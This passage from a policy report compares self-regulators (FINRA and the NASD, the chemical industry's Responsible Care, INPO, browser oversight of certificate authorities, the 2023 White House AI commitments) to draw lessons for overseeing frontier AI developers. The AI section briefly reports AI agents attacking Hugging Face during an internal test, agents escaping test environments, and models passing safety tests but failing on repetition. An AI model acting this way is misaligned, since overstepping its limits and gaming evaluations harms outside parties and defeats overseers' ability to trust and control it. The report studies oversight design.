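| Restitution ordered, $ million | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 | 17.1 |

In 2025, FINRA barred roughly one in 3,400 of the about 630,000 individuals it oversees. Its fines rose from $66 million in 2024 to $77.6 million in 2025, but the yearly total depends heavily on a few large cases. One $26 million fine against Robinhood Securities made up about a third of the 2025 total, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

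The membership law makes a bar or an expulsion severe. A broker expelled from FINRA loses the legal right to trade, except on an exchange to which it belongs, whereas a company expelled from an ordinary trade association can keep selling to the same customers. A barred individual cannot work for any member firm. Expulsion is serious enough that a federal appeals court, in an ongoing constitutional challenge, stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel one firm before the SEC could review the case.

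### Who pays for FINRA

FINRA receives no tax money. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects $1.62 billion in operating revenue and $1.22 billion in operating expenses. About two-thirds of the revenue comes from regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's income, its trading volume and the number of people it registers. Another quarter comes from charges for services such as registration and qualification exams. Most of the rest comes from exchanges and other regulators that pay FINRA to do work for them.

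The industry funds FINRA, but firms cannot use that money as leverage the way members of a voluntary body can. A broker that stops paying over a ruling it dislikes risks losing its membership, and with it most of its business. FINRA also had $2.3 billion in reserves at the end of 2025, enough to cover almost two years of operating expenses. The reserves originally came from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, which the NASD had owned.

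FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget, and says it could meet that budget without imposing any. It also says it ignores fines when it sets staff pay. This removes an obvious financial motive for fining firms. The board or its finance committee must approve any use of the money, which can go only to certain purposes, such as investor education, staff training and new technology. In 2025 FINRA spent $27.7 million on tools for examinations, investigations and other regulatory work, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

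FINRA's member firms pay for enforcement as a group and can get back what FINRA does not spend, so they have a financial reason to prefer a cheaper regulator. In 2025, FINRA approved $150 million in rebates to its members and cut its staff from about 4,200 to 3,700, mainly through buyouts and a reorganization. It attributes the rebates to unexpectedly high fee income and the cuts to a drive for efficiency.

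### Who sits on the board

In June 2026 FINRA's board had 12 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. The chair, Scott Curtis, came from the brokerage firm Raymond James. Under by-laws the SEC approved in 2007, member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms elect three, mid-sized firms one and large firms three, so large firms cannot fill all the elected seats. The board appoints the other industry governors.

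It also appoints the public governors from candidates nominated by a committee, which cannot have more industry governors than public ones. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker but may have had one in the past. The 2026 group included a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler, a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, and two former directors of the SEC division that oversees trading. People with these backgrounds understand the business, but neither voters nor public officials chose them to represent the public.

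The statute requires only fair representation of member firms and at least one director who represents investors and the companies that issue securities. The public majority comes from FINRA's by-laws, which count as rules, so the industry could not abolish it without going through the SEC.

### Supervised delegation

FINRA is an example of supervised delegation. It has its own staff and is funded by its members, but it relies on federal law to require firms to join and to make its rules and penalties binding. Without the statute and the SEC, a broker facing a ban could resign and keep trading. FINRA would then resemble the early NASD, but without the NASD's price privilege.

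The SEC also depends on FINRA. The SEC could revoke FINRA's registration, but about 3,200 firms would then have no association to join. It would have to exempt them or find a replacement for FINRA, and arrange for thousands of examinations a year. The SEC therefore can't easily make a credible threat of revocation, and it controls FINRA mainly through its smaller powers over rules, penalties and individual officers.

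The SEC's control is weakest over cases FINRA chooses not to bring. It can judge those choices only from inside information about FINRA, and it examines FINRA's regulatory program, budget, pay and governance. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks the SEC's oversight. The SEC's examiners therefore supply the verification that keeps a self-regulatory organization strict in van Koten's model.

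## How well FINRA and its predecessor have policed brokers

FINRA's statistics count only the cases it brings, so the cases it missed are harder to find. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from a pricing scandal in the 1990s and two investment frauds that collapsed in 2008 and 2009. Economists have also used FINRA's records to study everyday misconduct.

### The missing prices on Nasdaq

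In the early 1990s the NASD regulated stockbrokers and also ran the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers on Nasdaq, called market makers, offered to buy a stock at one price (the bid) and sell it at a slightly higher one (the ask). The gap between the best bid and the best ask, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors. If the best bid was $20 and the best ask was $20.25, an investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so a dealer could have undercut its rivals by asking $20.125, which would have halved the loss.

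In many stocks, dealers rarely undercut each other this way. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them, including Apple, almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. If every price is a multiple of a quarter, the spread can't be less than 25 cents. Trading volume and other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which raised the possibility that the dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

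Newspapers reported the finding that NASDAQ dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths much more often, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, according to *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994). Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. The publicity may not have been the only cause, because at a meeting on May 24 an NASD executive had urged dealers to narrow their spreads. But the cost of dealing in Microsoft shares surely didn't halve overnight, which suggests that the earlier spreads were wider than costs required.

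The publicity also prompted investigations by the SEC and the Justice Department, as Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) recount. The SEC, which published its findings in 1996, had testimony from traders and data on individual dealers' quotes, which Christie and Schultz had lacked. Traders described a convention of quoting only in quarters of a dollar in stocks where dealers kept their own bids and asks at least 75 cents apart. More than 80% of the domestic stocks on Nasdaq's National Market System fitted the convention. Some traders enforced it by making angry phone calls to rivals who broke it or refusing to trade with them. One trader said that as a junior he had given in to the calls because he "wanted to be accepted."

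Not everyone accepted that dealers had colluded. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favored dealer whether or not it quotes the best price. A dealer that already has the orders gains little by improving its quote. Preference trading could also explain why the same dealers used odd eighths freely on Instinet, a private trading system where a better price did attract business. The phone calls are harder to explain this way, since they show that some dealers wanted to narrow their spreads and others tried to stop them. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had ever met and made an express agreement.

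### What the NASD knew

The NASD had known about the convention for years. At a June 1990 meeting of its Trading Committee, one member called the convention an "ethic", and two others said that a dealer who narrowed a spread would get phone calls about it. Staff from the NASD's legal and market surveillance departments attended. The committee decided to leave the matter to a traders' association.

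In 1992 a senior NASD executive sent top management a memo that described the missing odd eighths and the peer pressure, and recommended protecting dealers who offered better prices. The NASD did not investigate. After Forbes reported on the phone calls in 1993, the same executive told colleagues, "I believe this to be true." Yet when Christie and Schultz's findings appeared the next year, the NASD publicly denied them and began research to discredit them.

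The SEC thought the NASD's business interests had contributed to this failure. The NASD was competing with the New York Stock Exchange to attract companies, and it treated wide spreads mainly as a threat to that business. Dealers also had much influence over its committees. Every member of the subcommittee that studied spreads represented a market-making firm.

Dealers' influence also affected whom the NASD punished and whom it admitted. Some smaller brokers used an automated system to trade against dealers' quotes, which the dealers disliked. The SEC found that the NASD focused its enforcement on activity on this system while being lax about rules that bound the dealers. For applicants who were likely to use the system, one district committee also imposed membership standards that the NASD's rules did not permit.

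Some of the NASD's failures were not typical of self-regulation. From February to December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, forty times the rate on the New York Stock Exchange, which was also a self-regulatory organization but ran a different kind of market.

The SEC censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. As a result of the settlement and an earlier internal review, people from outside the industry became a majority on the NASD's board, a separate subsidiary took over regulation, and professional hearing officers replaced brokers in presiding over disciplinary cases. The NASD also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and staff, including an audit trail to follow each order from receipt to execution. New SEC rules, which took effect in stages from January 1997, required Nasdaq's public quotes to include the better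 prices that dealers had been offering on private systems.

Self-regulation without state oversight would have failed here. The NASD had the evidence and at least one executive who understood it, but it did nothing until academics published the pattern and public authorities stepped in. The SEC could force changes because Congress had given it intermediate penalties in 1975. Before then, it could do little to a failing SRO except write new rules or end its registration.

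But the SEC had also been slow. Its own 1963 study had described these dealers sharing information about customers' trades and refusing to honor their quotes. The SEC brought only four enforcement actions against SROs between 1980 and 1992, and it opened its Nasdaq investigation only after two professors had made the news.

### Five warnings about Allen Stanford

Allen Stanford's brokerage in Houston sold certificates of deposit, normally a safe form of fixed-term savings, from a bank he owned in Antigua. The bank promised high, steady returns and claimed to invest the money safely. The scheme had taken in about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut it down in February 2009, and investors would never recover most of that money.

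FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out why its examiners had missed Stanford's fraud. Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, found that the NASD had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. One was an anonymous letter from a self-described insider who called the business a "massive Ponzi scheme". An NASD analyst in Washington had learned in training that certificates of deposit were generally not securities, so he concluded that the NASD had no jurisdiction and sent the letter to the SEC. The Dallas office, which examined Stanford's firm, could see from a database entry that the letter existed, but nobody there read it until May 2009.

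The NASD examiner who led a routine inspection of Stanford's brokerage in 2005 was suspicious. Stanford's bank paid the brokerage 3% of each deposit every year, whereas in his experience banks rarely paid more than $50 for a referral. He thought that if the advertised returns were real, the firm was "smarter than Goldman Sachs." That July the SEC's Fort Worth office sent the NASD a five-page letter explaining why the returns were implausible. The examiner read it quickly, took it to mean that the SEC was handling the fraud itself, and stopped looking into the deposits.

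The Dallas office opened a separate investigation in response to the letter, but jurisdiction came up again. An enforcement lawyer kept insisting that the deposits were not securities. An examiner with no legal training, helped by a paralegal, had to assess the SEC's argument that they were. No one at the NASD did a full legal analysis. Bowsher and colleagues point out that the staff could also have claimed jurisdiction by showing that customers were selling shares to buy the deposits. The investigation ended with a $10,000 fine for misleading advertising. Customers held $1.5 billion of the deposits in October 2004, so most of the money came in after the first warnings.

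The SEC's Fort Worth office had suspected a Ponzi scheme even earlier, in 1997, two years after Stanford's brokerage registered, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2010). SEC examiners reported likely fraud in 1997, 1998, 2002 and 2004, but the enforcement staff refused to pursue it. Senators heard at the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the SEC Inspector General's Report* (2011) that this was partly because the staff considered the case difficult and novel. When the SEC finally passed the matter to the NASD, the head of the NASD's Dallas office was shocked. She could not see how the NASD, which couldn't issue subpoenas, could succeed where the SEC had struggled, but she didn't tell the SEC this.

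Both regulators also had a revolving-door problem. The former head of the NASD's Dallas office became Stanford's head of compliance in 2006, and an SEC enforcement official who had helped block action against Stanford later sought work with him. Bowsher and colleagues found no sign that the NASD official's move had compromised later examinations.

### Why nobody caught Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a legitimate trading firm and, on another floor of the same building, a Ponzi scheme disguised as an investment advisory business. FINRA and the NASD examined the trading firm at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. Madoff told the examiners each time that he had no customers.

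The last routine examination of Madoff's firm, in 2007, took one examiner 78.5 hours. He toured the 18th and 19th floors of the building but did not know about the 17th, where Madoff ran the fraud. Madoff gave him bank statements for the trading business but none for the advisory accounts, which were at a different bank. The examiner found that the firm had understated its capital, which was more than $543 million, by $7,201.68.

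Bowsher and colleagues found no evidence that FINRA had received a complaint about Madoff's fraud, but its examiners had come across clues. A related brokerage was receiving large monthly payments from Madoff, supposedly for handling trades. Such fees normally vary with trading volume, yet the payment was exactly $581,150.17 in eight months of 2005. The brokerage later admitted that Madoff was paying it to bring in clients.

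Under a contract with the SEC, FINRA also operated the database that held Madoff's registration as an investment adviser. From September 2006, the public version on the SEC's website showed that he claimed to manage $17 billion for 23 clients. FINRA's examiners had no direct access to the database, and their procedures did not tell them to check the public version.

The SEC had much more information. Its inspector general told the Senate that it received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, one of which gave about 30 reasons to suspect a Ponzi scheme (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). In response to these and other warnings, the SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations but never checked with an independent party whether Madoff was making the trades he claimed. Two of the examinations ran at the same time in different offices, and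 one team learned about the other from Madoff.

The table compares what the two regulators did.

| | FINRA and the NASD | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford: warnings | At least five sources, 2003–05 | Its own examiners, four times from 1997 to 2004 |
| Stanford: response | $10,000 fine for advertising; no fraud investigation until 2008 | No charges until 2009 |
| Madoff: warnings | No known complaints; some clues in examinations | Six substantive complaints from 1992 |
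| Madoff: response | Routine examinations of the trading firm | Three examinations and two investigations, none of which verified his trades |

The SEC did no better than the SRO on Stanford and, given what it knew, did worse on Madoff. Brokers don't control the SEC, so industry control can't fully explain these failures. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009) found no evidence that personal or financial connections had influenced SEC staff, and attributed the failure to breakdowns in how the agency ran its inquiries. Staff at both organizations relied too much on what firms told them and were reluctant to pursue cases that looked difficult.

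This comparison may make FINRA look better than it should, because FINRA's inquiry was less thorough than Kotz's. Kotz's office searched about 3.7 million emails and took evidence from 122 people, including former employees. FINRA's committee consisted of FINRA governors, and the committee's lawyers conducted 60 interviews, all with current FINRA staff.

Dividing the work between two regulators also caused failures. In the Stanford case, the NASD sent the SEC a warning in 2003, and the SEC sent the NASD one in 2005. In the Madoff case, the NASD had independent trading data but did not know about Madoff's claims. The SEC knew about the claims, and its examiners drafted a letter asking the NASD for the data, but they never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. An expert who advised the inspector general concluded that the data would have exposed the fraud.

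Bowsher and colleagues recommended that FINRA set up a dedicated fraud unit, send serious allegations straight to senior management, and check firms' figures against outside sources such as banks. They also wanted Congress to give FINRA authority over investment advisers.

### Brokers with misconduct records

Frauds this large are rare, and there is far more evidence on ordinary misconduct. FINRA's public register, BrokerCheck, lists each broker's past jobs, customer disputes and penalties. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used it to trace the careers of about 1.2 million "financial advisers", a group that includes all registered brokers, between 2005 and 2015. They left out entries that did not clearly suggest wrongdoing, such as personal bankruptcies, and found that 7.28% of advisers had a misconduct record.

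This share includes every broker with any misconduct on record, so the share who offend in a given year is much smaller. Some of the records are settled disputes, and a firm may settle a weak claim to avoid legal costs. However, the median settlement was $40,000, which seems high for a baseless claim.

Employers often punished misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed it lost their jobs by the following year, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. About 72 of every 100 offenders therefore either kept their jobs or soon found new ones in the industry. Those who returned took a pay cut of about 10% and tended to join firms that employed more advisers with records of misconduct. To rule out differences between firms or local economies, Egan and colleagues compared offenders with other advisers at the same firm, in the same county and at the same time. They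 got similar results for firms that had closed, where everybody had to find a new job.

About a third of the advisers with misconduct records were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so the register offered a useful warning about who would harm customers next. Firms also differed widely. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer had a record, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Goldman Sachs. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in customers who do not know that the register exists or how to read it.

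These results are a serious criticism of FINRA, which had the records and the power to bar people. They don't show that a government agency would have done better, because everyone in the study was under FINRA's authority. The problem has persisted. *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2024) puts the share of advisers with a history of serious misconduct at about one in fifteen, rising to one in six in some regions and firms.

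The register can also understate misconduct, because brokers can ask arbitrators to expunge a customer's complaint from public view. Customers who win in arbitration get nothing if the broker can't pay. FINRA can suspend a firm for not paying, but suspension has little effect on a firm that has already closed.

### What FINRA does well

FINRA has removed many people from the business, barring about 1,300 individuals from 2020 to 2025. It has also won large sums for customers. In 2008, its settlements over auction-rate securities, investments that holders suddenly found they could not sell, returned $1.172 billion.

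FINRA's penalties have become less frequent. From 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms and barred 433 people a year, according to Bowsher and colleagues. From 2020 to 2025, the averages were about 3 firms and 215 people. The industry shrank over that time, but not nearly enough to explain the change. FINRA now bars about half as large a share of registered people. Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may be settling more problems informally or becoming more lenient, but the number of penalties isn't enough to tell which.

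Market surveillance is probably FINRA's clearest success, at least in what it can observe. In 1994 the NASD could not rely on dealers to report trades on time. FINRA now tracks orders, quotes and trades across dozens of exchanges. The SEC's inspector general obtained FINRA's order records, among other data, to reconstruct Madoff's trading for March 2005.

FINRA also deserves credit for publishing the register that Egan and colleagues used to criticize it. The register lets customers check a broker before handing over any money and gives researchers data on all brokers. Few regulators give outsiders such detailed material for checking their work.

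### What the record means for AI

Public evidence would be as useful in AI as it was on Nasdaq, where Christie and Schultz could look for odd-eighth quotes without the NASD's permission. If an AI industry body published its test results, the incidents reported to it and its decisions, rather than only certificates, outside researchers could look for similar patterns, such as a developer whose models always pass by a narrow margin.

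In the Stanford case, staff hesitated to investigate even an obvious fraud because they doubted whether a deposit was a security. If an AI body had authority only over models that developers release to the public, its staff might hesitate in the same way over an internal test. Yet internal tests can cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one. Madoff's examiners took the firm's word for which businesses it ran. An AI examiner who sees only the models and computers that a developer chooses to disclose could make the same mistake. Records from cloud providers or chip suppliers might reveal a training run that the developer had left out.

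Other parts of FINRA's experience are less useful for AI oversight. Its most common serious penalty is to remove an individual, which works well against a dishonest salesperson. But releasing an untested model is usually a company's decision, and barring one engineer would not prevent it. FINRA also learns of much misconduct from customers who complain when they lose money. An AI developer's customers may have no reason to complain if it skips a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

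The biggest difference between overseeing brokers and overseeing frontier AI developers is the amount of data available. Researchers could estimate a misconduct rate of 7% because they had records on more than a million people. Suppose there are five frontier developers and that, under a lax overseer, each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is about 61%. A strict overseer that cut each developer's annual risk to 0.1% would raise that chance to 95%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of overseer the public had. Under the lax overseer, the chance of a clean record would fall to 5% only after about 60 years.

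An overseer could instead count smaller failures, such as agents escaping a test environment or models passing a safety test but failing when it is repeated. Such failures may be common if California's account of OpenAI's testing is right. But the developer that looks hardest for them will probably report the most, so one that barely looks could appear safest. Counts of late trade reports had the same problem until the SEC compared the times that both sides of each trade had recorded. It found that dealers had reported about 6.7% of the trades in its sample late without marking them as late.

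## Penalties that work without a statute

FINRA can end a broker's career because federal law makes membership compulsory. A scheme that companies can leave needs another way to penalize cheating. The chemical and nuclear industries each tried to create one after a disaster. Browser makers found a stronger way to penalize websites, largely by making violations public. In 2023, AI companies made promises to the White House that carried no penalty if broken.

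### Chemical makers and the velvet glove

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 by requiring all its members to adopt a program called Responsible Care.

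The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. Every year companies graded their own progress and sent the results to the association. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the first large statistical test of the program.

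King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using a federal database to which factories must report their toxic emissions. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large firms that owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with those expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

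Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the program. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in one set of models they improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between firms. However, that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Across the whole industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. An association that published only its members' emissions could therefore have credited the program with a large reduction.

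Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. For example, a company struggling to cut pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the program look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. If regulators pressured a Dow plant in New Jersey, Dow might join the program, which would also enroll its plant in Louisiana, where nothing else had changed.

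They applied this method to data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the program. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset almost four years of cuts. The estimate assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. An earlier version of the study covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no average effect in most tests and an increase of 7% to 9% in some. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither research team found that the program reduced pollution.

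The program may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. In separate work on the same period, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that participation prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Accidents may have fallen more than pollution because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from emissions falls on neighbors. Companies would then have had their own reasons to follow good advice about preventing explosions.

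### Outside audits of chemical plants

From 2005 the association required outside certification, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report in an early draft that accredited firms audited a company's headquarters and facilities, and that the company had to renew its certificate every three years. The auditors checked whether the company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions.

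Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The growth of government regulation may partly explain these results, because it left less for a private scheme to add. Government rules covered 13% of the program's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

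The audits also did little to change the incentives. They made missing procedures more likely to be noticed, but a company could have every procedure in place and still pollute heavily. They also didn't make expulsion more damaging. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits and that hazardous air pollutants have fallen 6% since 2017. Those figures cover only members, so they don't show whether other companies did better or worse.

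King later concluded that effective programs rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

### Nuclear operators and Peach Bottom

The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*, because one more serious accident could have turned the public against every plant in the country. Cooperation was easier than in the chemical industry because there were far fewer companies. Regulation also limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on training was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less.

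INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to watch a plant's operators at work. The team reports to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It doesn't publish the ratings, but chief executives hear how their plants compare at a private annual meeting. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Because the utilities own the insurer, each has a financial stake in the others' safety. But federal rules require plants to carry insurance, so even this private penalty depends partly on public law.

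Philadelphia Electric, which ran the two reactors at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, resisted this pressure for years. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to a committee of the company's board, and the company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO first told the chief executive in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant a 5, and Pate wrote to him that standards were "unacceptably low". More letters and meetings followed in 1986, but the rating improved only to 4. The NRC's chairman also raised concerns privately with the chief executive.

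On March 31, 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigators then heard allegations that almost all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some point. Some had played video games or fought with rubber bands. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) also blamed plant and corporate managers for failing to identify and correct the problem.

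INPO had more influence after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate warned the board committee that the company's approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. The company at first refused to let INPO read the records of its investigation into the sleeping operators. INPO could not subpoena them, and the chief operating officer agreed to share them only after a long phone call in which Pate insisted on INPO's right to know. Pate's letter to the board committee followed in January 1988. Austin resigned about three weeks later, and the chief executive retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, links both departures to INPO's criticism.

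INPO had identified the management problem more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, but could not make the company fix it. The company's leaders lost their positions only once the reactors were idle and the NRC controlled their restart. The shutdown cost about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC's $1.25 million fine, the largest in its history, was about half a percent of that.

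King and Lenox report that Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. It is hard to establish how much of the improvement in nuclear safety INPO caused, because every American operator belonged to it and there were no non-members for comparison.

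### How browsers police certificate authorities

Browser makers can punish a company without a regulator. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to confirm that the site isn't an impostor. The site presents a certificate, a signed file that links its web address to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the address.

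Most trusted authorities can issue a certificate for any address, so one careless authority endangers every site. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, created false certificates for Google and other sites, which someone used to spy on internet users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within a month of the discovery.

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which certificate authorities their software will trust. They require regular audits, but DigiNotar's collapse showed that a false certificate could circulate for weeks before anyone noticed. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. The authority submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp. Chrome has required these timestamps for all new certificates since 2018 and displays a warning if they are missing.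 Apple introduced a similar rule later that year.

The logs are hard to falsify. A log's software computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until a single one represents the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final fingerprint, and anyone who had kept an earlier copy of it could detect the change. Checking that a log of a billion certificates includes a particular one takes only about 30 fingerprints, because 30 rounds of pairing reduce a billion entries to one. The owner of a web address can also search the logs for certificates it never requested.

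A log can't show whether a certificate authority checked the applicant's identity properly, and it reveals a false certificate only after the authority has created it. But the authority can't keep a certificate secret and still have it work normally in Chrome.

### Symantec and Entrust

In September 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec said its employees had produced 23 certificates for internal tests. Google quickly found more in the logs, and Symantec admitted to another 164 for registered addresses and 2,458 for unregistered ones. Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, two years before it imposed that rule on all authorities.

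In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch of improper Symantec certificates in the logs. The resulting inquiry found that Symantec had let outside partners issue certificates with too little supervision. Google said the problem cast doubt on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec replied that only 127 were faulty and called Google's claims exaggerated. Google nevertheless announced a schedule for rejecting all certificates from Symantec's old system, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chrome began rejecting the last of the old certificates in October 2018, three years after the first discovery.

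Entrust lost browsers' trust faster. In March 2024 the company was found to have issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. The industry's rules gave it five days to revoke them, but Entrust resisted because revocation would disrupt its customers. Engineers and browser makers questioned the company in a public forum that also contained a record of its earlier broken promises. In June Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, and Mozilla and Apple made similar decisions. Entrust sold its public certificate business in early 2025.

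Browser makers excluded Entrust for breaking the rules and failing to reform, without having to show that its errors had harmed anyone. The NRC, by contrast, closed Peach Bottom only when it had lost confidence in the plant's safety.

This scheme provides the strongest case of the four for technical assurance without a state. Any violation that shows in a certificate is almost certain to be detected, and the penalty is the loss of the entire business, so few violations could be worth the risk. The evidence doesn't depend on the authority's honesty or on an inspector's access. Browser makers also lose almost nothing when they exclude an authority, because authorities aren't an important source of their income and websites can get certificates elsewhere, sometimes for free.

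Excluding Symantec took longer partly because the company had issued a large share of the web's certificates, and rejecting them overnight would have produced warnings on many legitimate sites. Browser makers therefore gave site owners time to switch. With Entrust, they let existing certificates run until they expired.

Browser makers have conflicts of interest too. Google opened its own certificate authority in 2017, while it was deciding what to do about Symantec. But outsiders could judge that decision because the certificates were public and Mozilla examined the same evidence. Governments can also limit browser makers' power. A 2024 EU regulation requires browsers to recognize certain certificates from authorities that member states supervise.

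### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

The first major AI commitments had neither public logs nor gatekeepers. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

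The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, while the other ten averaged 41%. This doesn't show that membership improved their conduct, since members were also mostly the companies with the most advanced models and largest safety teams.

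Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. Companies scored 17% on average, and eleven scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three.

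These scores measure disclosure, so actual security may have been better. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish what they did. Some of the companies that scored zero did little model development. Scores could also be too high. The average for labeling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, largely because companies that made no such models received the points automatically.

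The study cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior, because it has no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. All sixteen companies published information about what their models could do, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments, and outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept them. A company that ignored a commitment faced no set penalty.

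### Who could shut out a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer depends on other companies for computing power, chips, insurance and revenue. Each is a potential gatekeeper, a party that could shut the developer out of its market by refusing to do business with it.

| Gatekeeper | What it could refuse | How a developer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
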